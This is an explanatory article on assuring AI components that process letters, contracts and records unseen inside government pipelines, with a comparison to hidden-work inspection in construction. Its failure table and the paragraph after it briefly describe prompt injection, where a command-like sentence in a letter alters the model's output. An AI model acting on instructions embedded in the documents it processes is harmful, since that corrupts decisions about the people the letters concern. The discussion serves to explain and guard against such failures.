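# Assuring AI components that run unseen inside back-office data pipelines

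## What are these components, and why does nobody see their work?

Organisations that receive documents in bulk, such as benefit offices, insurers, banks and hospitals, now often process them through a pipeline instead of having a clerk type each one into a computer. A pipeline is a chain of automatic steps in which each step's output is the next step's input. Some of these steps are now AI models. Such a model is a hidden component if normally no person sees its individual outputs before another system or office acts on them. Anyone who relies on a hidden component needs assurance, which is evidence, gathered by a stated method, that the component does what its owner claims.

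When a woman writes to a benefit office to say that she has moved, a machine scans her letter. Optical character recognition software turns the scanned image into text that other programs can process. In the next step, extraction, a model pulls out particular values, here her name, reference number and new address. Classification then assigns the letter to a category, "change of address". Routing sends it to a queue, a person or a further step, in this case a program that overwrites the old address in her case file. Her next payment notice goes to the new address, although no member of staff has read her letter.

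Now suppose the model read 14 Mill Lane as 74 Mill Lane. If it had returned a blank, the next program could have rejected the value and flagged it for a clerk. But 74 Mill Lane looks like an address, so it raises no alarm. An output that is wrong but has the right form is called a silent error.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and benefits, runs a similar component. About 5,000 letters a month come back undelivered to its Child Maintenance Group, and staff used to spend around 20 minutes on each, or more than 1,600 hours a month. According to DWP's *CMG Return Letters processing* (2025), a computer vision tool now finds the address and reference number on the scanned letter and converts them to text. The record provides for a person to read the letter when the tool cannot extract an address, but not when it extracts the wrong one, although the department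 lists a wrong address among the risks. The entry under "model performance" is "N/A". The arrangement makes economic sense, because a clerk who checked every address would use up much of the time the tool saves.

### The letter scanner at the Department for Work and Pensions

A larger DWP system handles "whitemail", the department's name for post that has no automatic handling rule, which is roughly everything except its own forms. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, an official transparency record from November 2025, describes two tools that together process about 25,000 letters a day. After the mail unit scans a letter, software converts the text, including handwriting, and removes personal data. The Vulnerability Scanner then compares the text with eight themes, including suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse, and drug and alcohol misuse. Letters that match none of the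 themes go to Whitemail Insights, which assigns each letter one of nine labels, such as change of address or change of bank.

Both tools use BART, a language model that Facebook's AI researchers described in 2019. It has about 406 million parameters, which is small by present standards. BART can sort texts into categories without having seen training examples for them. The software turns each label into a statement, such as "this letter is about debt", and the model estimates how probable it is that the letter implies the statement. If the estimate passes a threshold, the letter gets the label. The wording of the labels and the level of the threshold therefore heavily affect what the scanner catches, and the developers adjusted both during testing.

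A flag puts the letter's identification number and theme on a daily list, but does not change anyone's benefit. An analytics team assesses the list and passes it to the benefit offices or to teams that support vulnerable people. Staff there can call up the scanned letter, read it and decide whether to step in. DWP justifies the system by its speed, telling Parliament in 2024 that finding vulnerable people in its post now took a day instead of weeks.

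The record contains much less about accuracy. DWP names the measures it used, including precision and recall, but gives no values for them. Its developers tested the model on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some publicly available examples and two real letters with the personal details removed. The model passed this test "without failure", but the developers had also used these documents to tune the labels and thresholds, so the result is weak evidence of how well the model handles incoming post. After launch, staff reviewed outputs every day, and the department reports that precision improved as they adjusted the thresholds. It reports nothing similar for recall. Staff can find false alarms by checking the flagged letters, but somebody has to read unflagged letters to find the ones the scanner missed.

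Anna Dent pointed out this gap in *DWP AI* before the record was published. She had learned through freedom-of-information requests that the scanner dated from 2023 and used a "pre-trained" model, and she asked who had trained it and whether it picked up all vulnerable people. The record answers the first question by naming BART, but the second is still open.

Another objection is that the scanner may delay the letters it doesn't flag. If the number of staff stays the same, every letter they take out of turn makes the others wait longer, including any urgent ones the scanner missed. The department's answer is that the scanner adds to the existing process without replacing any of it. The minister Andrew Western (2025), in the written answer *Department for Work and Pensions*, told Parliament that the tool "complements existing systems" and helps to prioritise post for those most in need, and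 according to the transparency record the ordinary casework continues as before. This answers the concern that unflagged letters go unread, but not the concern about delay, because an additional service may still draw on the same working hours. Neither document gives waiting times for unflagged letters. The likely delay depends on how many letters the scanner flags, a number the department leaves out of the record.

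### Three ways of being unseen

A component can escape notice in three separate ways, and curing one of them does nothing for the others.

The first is that no employee reads the output. This is true of the returned-letters tool whenever it extracts something that looks like an address. It is partly true of the letter scanner, because staff look at the letters on the daily list but no one routinely checks the rest, which the scanner has marked "not vulnerable".

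Second, the person affected may not know. Toth (2025), in *AI use for welfare system in doubt*, reported that, according to DWP's internal data protection assessment, letter writers "do not need to know about their involvement in the initiative". Meagan Levin of the charity Turn2us called this deeply troubling because such letters contain medical and financial details. In Western's written answer *Social Security Benefits* (2025), DWP promises to tell customers when it has made an automated decision in their case and how to ask for a human review. That promise is of little use to someone whose letter the scanner misjudged, because DWP says the scanner decides nothing, and the record's entry on appeals is accordingly "N/A". A similar mismatch appears in Computer Weekly's *DWP accused of shielding AI deployments from public scrutiny* (2025). When Amnesty International and Big Brother Watch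 criticised the secrecy around AI across the benefits system, DWP replied that its staff make all decisions on entitlement and payment. Sorting happens before those decisions and can determine when staff first see a case.

The third way is that the organisation itself has no record of the model, which can easily happen when the model comes inside software bought for some other reason. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that collects US agencies' inventories of their AI uses, does not expect them to list every such case. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* calls it "impracticable" to require a separate report for each use of AI in off-the-shelf products, and asks agencies instead to certify in consolidated form that such uses exist. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026)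 cites a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, which found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of 20 agency inventories. The British government limits its public records to tools that deal directly with citizens or significantly influence decisions about them, so many sorting tools may be left out.

### How common they are

These gaps make hidden components hard to count. The US inventory is the best recent source, but it groups AI uses by field of work, such as science, administration or law enforcement, and not by whether anyone reads the outputs. Its total has grown quickly, from 710 entries for 2023 to 2,133 for 2024 and 3,611 for 2025, according to Das and colleagues.

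Some of that growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425 in a year, and its spokeswoman told the news site FedScoop that the jump came from fuller reporting, not from any major change in use (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, 2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts the overall rise at 105% because it starts from a count of 1,757 for 2024. From the 2,133 entries in the consolidated file, the increase is 69%.

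Not all of these systems are in use. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, found that nearly 60% of the uses with a known stage were at the pilot stage or earlier. It also found that many of the 2025 entries streamline operations and back-office processes. At the Social Security Administration, which pays US state pensions, 17 uses, or 52% of the agency's total, support service delivery and benefits processing. Across the government, administrative functions were the second most common category, after science, according to FedScoop, although agencies left the category blank for a significant portion of entries.

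The inventory includes pilots and retired projects, so it overstates the number of working systems. It also understates the number of models in use, because it omits the Defense Department and groups together AI that came with commercial software. It gives the least detail about tools that only sort and extract data, because agencies must report on impact assessments, monitoring and appeals only for "high-impact" uses, where the output is a principal basis for a decision. These made up 12% of the entries in 2025. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information.

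### The letter pipeline and its measures

Operators publish few numbers, so this example uses invented ones. A letter pipeline receives 25,000 letters a day. Its models extract five fields from each letter (name, reference number, date, address and bank account), put the letter in one of six categories and flag it if it is urgent. About 125 letters a day, or 0.5%, are urgent.

Any measurement of this pipeline needs ground truth, the correct answer for each item, which people usually establish by reading the item carefully. The error rate is the share of outputs that differ from ground truth. The five fields produce 125,000 values a day, so an error rate of 1% means 1,250 wrong values. If the errors are independent of one another, the error rate per letter is higher, at about 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵), so some 1,225 letters a day have at least one wrong field.

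The error rate is a poor guide to how well a component flags urgent letters. A component that never flagged anything would be wrong on only 125 letters in 25,000, an error rate of 0.5%, yet it would miss every person in urgent need. Two other measures help reveal this problem: precision, the share of flagged items that needed a flag, and recall, the share of items needing a flag that got one.

DWP has published both for a sister tool. Claimants of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, send messages to their case managers through an online journal, and a simple statistical model checks about two million of these a month for words that suggest a risk of harm. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* (2025) gives a precision of 15.3% and a recall of 79.7% for 2024. If the flag in the letter pipeline performed equally well, an ordinary day would look roughly like this:

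| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 554 | 654 |
| Not flagged | 25 | 24,321 | 24,346 |
| Total | 125 | 24,875 | 25,000 |

This component's error rate is 2.3%, more than four times that of the component that flags nothing, but it finds 100 people a day whom the other would miss. Low precision is normal when the target is rare, as DWP says of its own tool, and 554 false alarms may be acceptable if staff can dismiss them quickly.

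The table also lets us estimate the delay behind the complaint about queues. The 654 flagged letters are 2.6% of a day's post. If they take no longer to handle than other letters, moving them to the front lengthens a wait of ten working days to about ten and a quarter, which is a minor delay for most people. The 25 urgent letters without a flag matter far more, because they wait the full time. DWP guards against this in its journal system, where case managers still review every message that the model did not flag, but a pipeline that sends unflagged letters straight to another program has no such review.

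Recall figures are only as reliable as the labels used to calculate them. For the journal tool, DWP treated the flags that specialist staff had set under the earlier manual process as the correct answers, but those staff had flagged only messages containing particular key words. An urgent message without those words could therefore be labelled as not urgent. If the 2024 figures rest on similar flags, the tool's true recall may well be below 79.7%, because some urgent messages it missed would be counted as correctly left unflagged.

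### Why construction is a useful comparison

Builders had to vouch for parts they could no longer see long before software developers did. Steel reinforcement disappears into concrete, and the metal ties that hold the two layers of a cavity wall together disappear between them. The trade calls this concealed work, and a mistake in it can go unnoticed for years, as it did for about a decade in the Edinburgh school wall that fell in 2016. A badly set tie resembles a silent error because the finished wall looks the same with or without it. Construction handles the problem in several ways. Inspectors look before the covering goes on, certifiers test products, engineers take samples, and the law makes someone pay when a defect comes to light. Each has a possible counterpart for AI components. But checking a tie after the wall is closed means opening the wall, while the scanned letter usually stays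 on file, where anyone with access could compare it with what the model extracted. The output stays hidden mainly because of the cost of paying someone to look.

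## How do they fail without anyone noticing, and how far do the errors travel?

A silent error comes to light only when someone compares the output with the original document or with another fact that contradicts it. If nobody routinely checks, the error can pass through many later steps and stay on file for years. One early case involved an office photocopier, well before organisations put language models into their pipelines.

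### The photocopier that changed digits

In July 2013 David Kriesel, a German technology researcher, scanned a building plan on a Xerox machine and printed the result. The plan gave each room's floor area in a small box. The printout labelled one room as about 22 square metres and the plainly much larger room next to it as 14. The wrong digits were sharp and in the right typeface. Kriesel describes the error in *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, and ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* gives one of the changes as 21.11 to 14.13.

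The machine saved storage space by cutting the page image into small patches, grouping those that looked alike and keeping only one from each group. It then printed that patch everywhere the others in its group had appeared. If the matching was too loose, a 6 could be grouped with 8s and printed as a perfect 8. Kriesel had switched text recognition off, so the error came from replacing part of the image, not from misreading text.

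Both of the errors he describes in working documents could be spotted because the numbers were related. The large room had the small area, and in a cost table, where the entries normally rise from line to line, a 65 had become an 85. On a page of unrelated numbers, there would have been no such inconsistency to notice. Scanning the page twice and comparing the results would not always have revealed the errors either, because one of the two machines he tried made the same substitutions every time.

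Xerox's support staff had never heard of the problem. The company then pointed to a notice about character substitution in the machine's settings and said that the factory settings were safe. Kriesel reproduced the fault at the recommended setting, and on 12 August Xerox confirmed a software bug that had been in its machines for eight years and affected hundreds of thousands of devices. Xerox released patches within two weeks, but it sells through dealers and has no central list of customers, so it is unclear how many machines received them.

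The case also limits the advantage that document pipelines have over walls, because the scanned letter on file is a useful check only if the scan is accurate. An office that has destroyed the paper has no original to compare with the scan, so it will treat a changed digit as correct.

### Recruits sorted by the word "officer"

In 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had to hire 10,000 officers by the end of the year. It used an AI tool to sort applicants' résumés and find people who already worked in law enforcement, because they needed only four weeks of online training. Everyone else had to attend an eight-week course at the agency's academy in Georgia, which covered immigration law and firearms handling and included fitness tests.

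According to NBC News' *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026), the tool put anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer" into the experienced group. That included compliance officers and people who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers. The tool put most of the new applicants in this group, including many who had never worked for a police force.

The mistake was easy to miss because "law enforcement officer" was one of two valid categories, and a training office has no reason to send back a list of experienced recruits. The high share of experienced recruits may also have looked normal, since the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, maintains that the vast majority of the new officers came from law enforcement. ICE found the mistake in mid-autumn, more than a month into the hiring surge, and began to review résumés by hand.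 The reason officials looked is not public.

The account rests on two officials who spoke anonymously. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* relays the same two sources, so it is not a second confirmation. DHS confirmed an error, which it called a "technological snag" affecting about 200 hires. It said that those hires then reported for the full training and that nobody had gone on enforcement duty without appropriate training. The two officials did not know how many recruits had too little training or how many had begun making arrests. They said field offices train new officers further before sending them out.

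No one has established what kind of model ICE used, either. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1343* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of reported AI failures, lists both the developer and the system as unknown. A simple keyword search would behave exactly as the officials describe, whereas a modern language model can normally tell a compliance officer from a police officer unless its instructions are poor. The case is therefore better evidence about unchecked sorting than about language models.

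The error also affected a figure that the agency reported upwards. One of the officials told NBC News that ICE had met its target of 10,000 new officers on paper, but that it had not put that many on the street because it had to bring misclassified recruits back for training.

### The contract script at Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans and buys many services from private companies. In February 2025 a presidential order gave it 30 days to review all its contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, finished the first version of a script for the review on his second day in the job. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the script and the list of contracts the script had flagged, and published its findings in June 2025.

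The script ran a language model over each contract in two passes. In the first, the model extracted details such as the contract number and total value. In the second, it decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one the VA could cancel. Contracts that directly supported patient care were supposed to be safe. In both passes the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each document, about 2,500 words, and the opening pages of these contracts contain little more than summary information.

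The model put about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. In a separate analysis of the script's instructions, ProPublica traced such errors to outdated versions of contracts and to irrelevant numbers the model took from the page. The correct values were available in public databases.

Each of these entries looks unremarkable by itself, because a large department does sign contracts for $34 million, but it is absurd for the same amount to appear 1,100 times and add up to about $37 billion. Counting how often each value occurred would have revealed the fault in minutes, without anyone opening a contract.

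The second pass produced a different kind of error. For one contract, the model returned "not found" in every field and still labelled it munchable because it had no evidence of direct clinical support. The contract paid for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients, and described them as critical safety devices. The script had in effect treated missing information as a reason to cancel. Lavingia's corrections to the instructions could not catch such cases because, according to ProPublica, the only corrections made in response to earlier errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag.

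Lavingia acknowledged the flaws. He said that VA staff had later corrected the wrong values, that no contract was terminated "without human review" and that he would never advise anyone to run his code and simply follow its output. The VA's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, told ProPublica that decisions were based on "careful and methodical multilevel reviews by VA employees". If so, the final label was a suggestion to human reviewers, and only the extraction step was a fully hidden component.

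The reply is hard to test. The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one for the upkeep of a gene sequencing device used in cancer research. This overlap does not prove the script caused the cancellations, since staff might have chosen the same contracts anyway. But employees said they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, some had been given only hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited the defence to 255 characters. Democratic members of a Senate committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts, dozens more than the VA had listed for them. The VA's lists also contained significant errors. Whether human review catches a model's mistakes depends on how the organisation sets it up, which a later section covers.

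### Six types of failure

The incidents above and recent tests of document software suggest six types of failure. The table shows how each could occur in the letter pipeline and why the next program would accept the result.

| Type | Example | Why the next step accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value in valid form | The model returns a bank account number with two digits swapped | The number has the right length |
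| Omission | The writer reports a new address and a new bank account, and the model returns only the address | Many letters report only one change |
| Truncated input | The software passes on page one, and the plea for help is on page three | Page one reads like a whole letter |
| Category by keyword | A letter about a "debt of gratitude" goes to the debt team | "Debt" is a valid category |
| Missing recorded as zero | The urgency check crashes, and the next program reads the empty result as "not urgent" | Nearly all letters are not urgent |
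| Text taken as an instruction | The letter contains a sentence in the form of a command, and the model acts on it | The output has its usual form |

Wrong values are most dangerous when a later step hides an earlier step's error. *From Pixels to Pairs* (2026), a benchmark for extraction from noisy scans, gives an example. Text recognition software turned the date on a receipt, 7/6/2016, into "7/0z018". A simple format check would have caught the z, but the next step was a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, which returned 7/02/2018. That date is still wrong, but it would pass a format check.

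A model can also read a value correctly but put it in the wrong place. *CC-OCR V2* (2026), a test of models that read document images, describes cases in which a model recognised the numbers in a table but attached them to the wrong row or column headings. A program that only checked whether each number appears in the document would miss these errors.

Omission can happen before the model receives anything. Most pipelines first convert a Word file or PDF into plain text, and Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026), in *What the Author Wrote, What the Agent Reads*, examined what gets lost in that step. The Amazon researchers collected policy documents in which the author had marked some requirements in red or with a highlighter, then asked a model to list the requirements the author had singled out. Because the files record which text is coloured, the researchers could check the model's answers without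 relying on anyone's judgement.

They scored the answers with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which runs from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.69 with their own converter, which keeps colours, and 0.15 with Docling, a common converter that drops them. Without the colours, the model listed unmarked requirements as if the author had marked them about four times as often, and it did not report that it lacked the information. The result held for six models from two companies. About a third of some 6,460 documents contained deliberate colour or highlighting.

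Zhao and her colleagues were testing their own product against others, so their results call for some caution, but the loss is clearly avoidable because an existing tool that preserves formatting reached 0.59. Although they study silent omissions, they report that their own converter had been dropping footnotes, page headers and some tracked changes unnoticed until an outside benchmark exposed the problem.

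The last type in the table occurs because a language model receives both its operator's instructions and the letter's contents as text, and separates them imperfectly. A sentence in the letter that resembles an instruction can therefore change the output. Security specialists call this prompt injection when someone does it on purpose, but a writer could also do it by accident, for instance by asking the office to disregard everything above.

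A better model would help with misread digits and crude keyword sorting, but not with a script that cuts off the document, a converter that drops the colours or a database that stores a crash as "not urgent". These faults are in the ordinary software around the model, so a team that tests only the model will miss them.

### How errors pile up in the records

An error's reach depends partly on how long it survives. When the letter pipeline writes a wrong address into a case file, the entry stays there until somebody corrects it, and each new notice goes to the wrong house. The number of wrong entries in the files at any time follows from a rule that queueing theorists call Little's law:

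wrong entries on file = new wrong entries per day × average number of days before correction

Suppose a pipeline copies an address from each of 25,000 letters a day into case files, and the model misreads 1% of them. This adds 250 wrong addresses a day. If errors are found and corrected after an average of 20 working days, the files will settle at about 5,000 wrong addresses. If that takes 250 working days, roughly a year, they will settle at 62,500 with the same model. Halving the time errors last would reduce the number of wrong addresses as much as halving the error rate.

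ICE found its error after about a month, while the Xerox bug went unrecognised for eight years. Some errors produce signs that help people discover them. A notice sent to a wrong address may come back undelivered, and a person whose payment goes to the wrong account will probably call. An urgent letter that goes unflagged is less likely to produce such a sign, because its writer does not know that the flag exists.

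### When models edit the same document again and again

Some pipelines let a model rewrite the same record repeatedly, for example by updating a case summary whenever a new letter arrives. Each version is the starting point for the next, so an error in one can distort all later versions.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures how much damage models do to documents they edit. Such a test would normally require somebody to write out the correct result of every edit. The Microsoft researchers avoided this by using edits that can be undone. In one example, the model splits an organisation's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense. A fresh session of the model then merges the files back into a single list in date order. If the model has made no mistakes, the result matches the original.

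The score is the similarity between the original document *s* and the returned version *ŝ*, from 0 to 1 (reported here as a percentage). General measures of text similarity were too crude, so the researchers wrote a separate comparison program for each of 52 fields, from accounting to music notation. For a recipe, the program ignores reordered ingredients but lowers the score if 200 grams of butter become 800. Each test consisted of ten such round trips, or 20 edits, on real documents a few pages long, with some related but irrelevant files alongside.

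All 19 models lost content. The table shows the three best and three others, with the share of test runs that lost ten points or more in at least one round trip, which the researchers call a critical failure.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
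| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

The best three models lost about 25% on average, and all 19 averaged about 50%. A short test would have been misleading, because GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after two edits but 16 points apart after 20. Compounding the first loss doesn't predict the final result either. Gemini lost 3.2% in the first round trip, and at that rate it would have finished at 72% (0.968¹⁰), but it finished at 81%. The losses slowed but had not stopped by the end of the runs that were extended to 100 edits.

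The averages also hide how unevenly the damage occurs. The models returned many documents almost intact, then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single round trip. These rare failures account for about 80% of the total damage, so someone who checked a few early versions could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly left it in place but changed it. In a hidden component, the strongest models' errors are therefore harder to catch. A program can detect that a list has shrunk from 40 entries to 31, but it will not detect that one of 40 entries now contains a different amount.

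Python code was the main exception. Of the 19 models, 17 returned it almost without loss, but even Gemini met the researchers' 98% standard in only 11 of the 52 fields. The researchers point out that models do best in areas where developers can check answers automatically during training. Work on letters from the public is much harder to check that way.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* later warned against reading too much into the results. It describes the benchmark as a stress test whose score does not measure whether a model completed its task, and gives a loss of 19% to 34% for strong models and under 1% for Python. It also argues that commercial systems reduce the damage through verification steps and specialised tools. When the researchers gave four models basic tools for handling files and running code, the results got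 slightly worse, but Microsoft says this simple set-up does not represent a finished product.

*DocOps* (2026), a July benchmark of document tasks, offers some independent support for that last point. GPT-5.5 scored 13.8% when limited to a fixed set of document functions and 67.1% when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The software around a model can evidently make a large difference. However, Microsoft's note gives no figures for how much of the damage over 20 edits such software would prevent.

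The scores are probably out of date. OpenAI's models rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, and newer generations have appeared since. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 20-edit test on these newer models. The nearest evidence is *WordEval* (2026), a November benchmark of edits to Word documents, in which Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5 passed 87.1% of cases. Three human participants averaged 82.8%, and the other seven AI systems scored between 44.5% and 66.7%. Each case was a separate request, so the results do not show what happens when a model keeps working on its own earlier output.

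The 25% figure applies to designs in which a model repeatedly rewrites the record that others rely on. It is a poor guide to pipelines that read each letter once, and it should not be quoted as an error rate for extraction. A safer design keeps the original letters and produces each summary directly from them, so that a bad summary cannot become the source for the next one.

### From single answers to statistics

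Extracted values often end up in a table, where someone counts them. Even correct values can produce a misleading count, because the pipeline's rules determine which ones are included.

In *From Prompt to Variable*, Gun (2026) isolated this effect. Gun, an accounting researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, had four language models search 15,600 annual reports, filed by US companies between 2000 and 2025, for economic shocks such as the 2008 financial crisis or Covid-19. Gun stored the models' answers and then changed only the rules for processing them, so any difference in the results had to come from the rules.

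For each report, the model listed risks, current or past shocks, and expected shocks, with a supporting quotation for every entry. Under the original pipeline's acceptance rule, the quotations were checked against the report and the whole response was thrown away if any part failed. In the response for the chip maker Skyworks Solutions, 4 of the 32 risk quotations failed the check, so the pipeline also discarded a past shock whose own quotation was fine.

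Nothing has gone wrong yet if the table shows Skyworks as missing. The trouble begins if a later program stores the gap as a zero, which means "this company reported no shock". Gun expresses the consequence in a formula. Let *r* be the share of responses the pipeline accepts, *q* the share of those that contain a shock, and *p* the share of the rejected ones that would have contained one. The true share of positive responses is

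θ = *rq* + (1 − *r*)*p*

Recording rejected responses as zero removes the second term, so the result can only be too low. For Gemma 4 31B, one of the four models, the strict rule discarded 1,236 usable answers that contained a shock, out of 12,398 reports with a risk section. Storing those answers as zeros would have lowered the measured share by ten percentage points.

Leaving out the rejected reports avoids the false zeros but biases the sample, because the losses fell mainly on older and longer reports. Each model lost less than 12% of the reports, but they failed on different ones, so only 77.6% had an accepted answer from all four. That share rose to 98.6% when Gun judged each list separately. An office that discards difficult letters in the same way may end up with statistics that describe only the easy ones.

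Two further rules had a much larger effect. The first set whether to use only the report's section on risks or also the description of the business and management's discussion of the results. The second set whether to count only named events or also a residual label for other economic shocks. The table below gives the results of the combinations for Gemma 4 26B. The last column shows how much more often companies with a reported shock showed signs of debt trouble, after adjusting for year, industry and length of the risk section.

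| Sections used | Labels counted | Companies' reports with a shock | Difference in debt trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks only | Named events | 33.7% | −3.0 points |
| All three | Named events | 45.6% | −2.1 points |
| Risks only | Named and residual | 69.0% | 0.0 points |
| All three | Named and residual | 89.4% | +5.3 points |

The same stored answers give opposite results depending on the rules used. A third of the reports mention a shock under the narrowest rules, and the companies concerned look financially healthier than the rest. That share rises to nine in ten under the broadest rules, and the companies look less healthy. The relationship changed sign for all four models, although for two of them the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

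Neither 34% nor 89% is itself an error, because the two rules measure different things under the same name. The reversal is also fragile. Some of the residual entries described a company's own losses rather than a shock to the wider economy. After Gun removed the most likely of these and made two other adjustments, the change was no longer statistically detectable. The measure of debt trouble came from language models too. When Gun had two other models audit samples of the entries, they accepted only 25% to 44% of them under a strict definition, and no human readers have confirmed those verdicts. The experiment is strong evidence that processing rules can change a conclusion, but only weak evidence about economic shocks.

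Agreement between models also does not protect against a faulty rule they share. In a companion study of loan conditions, Gun looked at 220 reports in which all four models had recorded no financial threshold. A fuller reading found a threshold in 16 of them, and every miss came from the same pipeline rule.

The same could happen in a benefit office that reports how many of its letters mention debt. The figure would depend on the wording of the label, the threshold and what the software does with letters it cannot process, and a manager who sees only the monthly chart would know none of this. Gun could recalculate the results because the raw answers had been kept. An organisation that keeps only the finished table cannot tell whether a change in its figures came from the letters or from its own software.

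## How does construction check work before it is covered up?

Gun could redo the counts because the models' raw answers were still on file. Builders rarely have a comparable record, so the industry schedules its most important checks for the last moment when the work is still visible. Those checks only help if someone carries them out, and when a private partnership built 17 schools for Edinburgh in the early 2000s, nobody had the job of inspecting the work for the council.

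### The inspection and test plan

On a well-run site, the contractor writes an inspection and test plan before work starts. The plan is a table that lists each stage of the work, the standard it must meet, who checks it and what record they leave. Some stages are hold points, where work stops until a named person has inspected and released it. Others are witness points, where the contractor must tell the inspector when the work will happen but may carry on if the inspector doesn't come. The remaining stages may only need someone to look at the paperwork.

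A plan for the outside wall of a school hall might include these lines:

| Stage | Standard | Type of check | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties arrive on site | Type and length match the drawings | Document review | Delivery note |
| First few square metres of wall | Gap between the layers matches the drawings; ties sit at least 50 mm deep in both layers | Hold point | Signed sheet, photographs with a tape measure |
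| Rest of the wall | The same | Witness point | Site diary, photographs |
| Wall meets the steel frame | Ties to the frame are in place | Hold point | Signed sheet, photographs |

A hold point can leave bricklayers standing idle, so planners reserve it for work that would be dangerous if wrong and is about to be covered up. A witness point takes the builder little more than a phone call, but it protects less because a busy inspector will skip many of them. Both need a measurable standard. For example, an inspector can check with a tape measure whether a tie is 50 mm deep, but "ties properly fixed" is open to argument.

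The contractor's foreman normally checks first. The second check should come from someone the contractor doesn't pay. In Britain this has traditionally been the clerk of works, who inspects materials and workmanship on site for the client. An inspector can see a wall tie only until the next bricks cover it, so someone who visits once a fortnight will miss most of them.

The records are for people who need to know about the work after it has been covered up. A photograph of a tie beside a tape measure, filed with the place and date, is good evidence about that tie but no evidence about one a metre away. A signature identifies who accepted the work, and is only as reliable as that person's inspection.

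If the records are missing or doubtful, an engineer can open up the wall. The engineer finds the ties with a metal detector, then checks how they sit by removing some bricks or pushing a small camera through a drilled hole. Under the JCT contracts common in Britain, the client generally pays for this if the work is sound, and the builder pays if it is not. A later section covers the statistical question of how many places to open.

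### The wall at Oxgangs

Before school started on 29 January 2016, after a storm, about nine tonnes of masonry fell from an outside wall of Oxgangs Primary School in Edinburgh onto a footpath. The city council set up an independent inquiry under Professor John Cole, which reported in February 2017 and called the absence of injuries "a matter of timing and luck". *School infrastructure*, a report by the Scottish Parliament's education committee, draws on Cole's findings and on hearings held that June.

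Structural engineers found that the wind that morning was too weak to bring down a properly built wall. The ties let the wall's two layers, called leaves, resist the wind together. At Oxgangs the leaves stood too far apart, and many of the ties would have been too short even if the gap had been right.

In an invented example, a 200 mm tie that spans a 100 mm gap can sit 50 mm deep in each leaf. If the gap grows by just 30 mm and the tie still sits 50 mm deep in the inner leaf, only 20 mm is left for the outer one. A 175 mm tie in the same position would not reach the outer leaf.

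The order of work made such mistakes more likely. Good practice is to raise both leaves together, so the bricklayer can bed each tie in both as the wall goes up. Cole told the committee that the contractor had built the inner leaf first and the outer leaf later, to get a dry interior and finish the building sooner. The committee also heard that bricklayers were paid by the number of bricks they laid in a day, which gave them a reason to skimp on ties.

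Pupils returned to Oxgangs four days after the collapse, once temporary works had made the fallen section safe. Engineers inspected the other 16 schools by eye and advised that they were safe to occupy. A month after the collapse, having examined the failed wall, the same engineers recommended opening up similar walls at Oxgangs. The partnership that ran the schools then had all 17 surveyed in this way, and every one had the problem.

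At first, keeping children away from the outside walls seemed enough, because a leaf with bad wall ties falls outwards. Then contractors repairing Oxgangs found that header ties, which fix the masonry to the building's steel frame, were also missing. Without them, a wall can fall into a classroom. On 8 April, ten weeks after the collapse, it was decided to close all 17 schools, and the council had to find places for about 7,600 pupils and 740 nursery children.

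### Who was supposed to look

Edinburgh Schools Partnership, a company formed for the project, was responsible for providing and maintaining the schools under a public-private partnership, and the council paid it a regular charge. Several people could have caught the missing and badly fixed ties, but each check failed for a different reason.

The first check was the builder's own supervision, and the builder was in a hurry. The council should have been the second check. Under older contracts, clients had sent their own inspectors, but Cole said that lawyers had discouraged this because a client whose inspector passed a bad wall might share the blame. Allan Whyte of Aberdeenshire Council recalled that councils at the time were "being sold a model of risk transfer" and took a light-touch approach. The newer contracts also distanced the councils from the designers, who might otherwise have told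 them about poor work.

Local building standards officers, known in Scotland as verifiers, did visit the sites. The committee was surprised at how many of the verifiers' inspections dealt mainly with drains. It added that people mistake these visits for quality control, which is the owner's responsibility. The last formal barrier was the completion certificate, without which nobody may lawfully occupy a new building. Two of the schools never received one, and a third got one about seven years after it opened.

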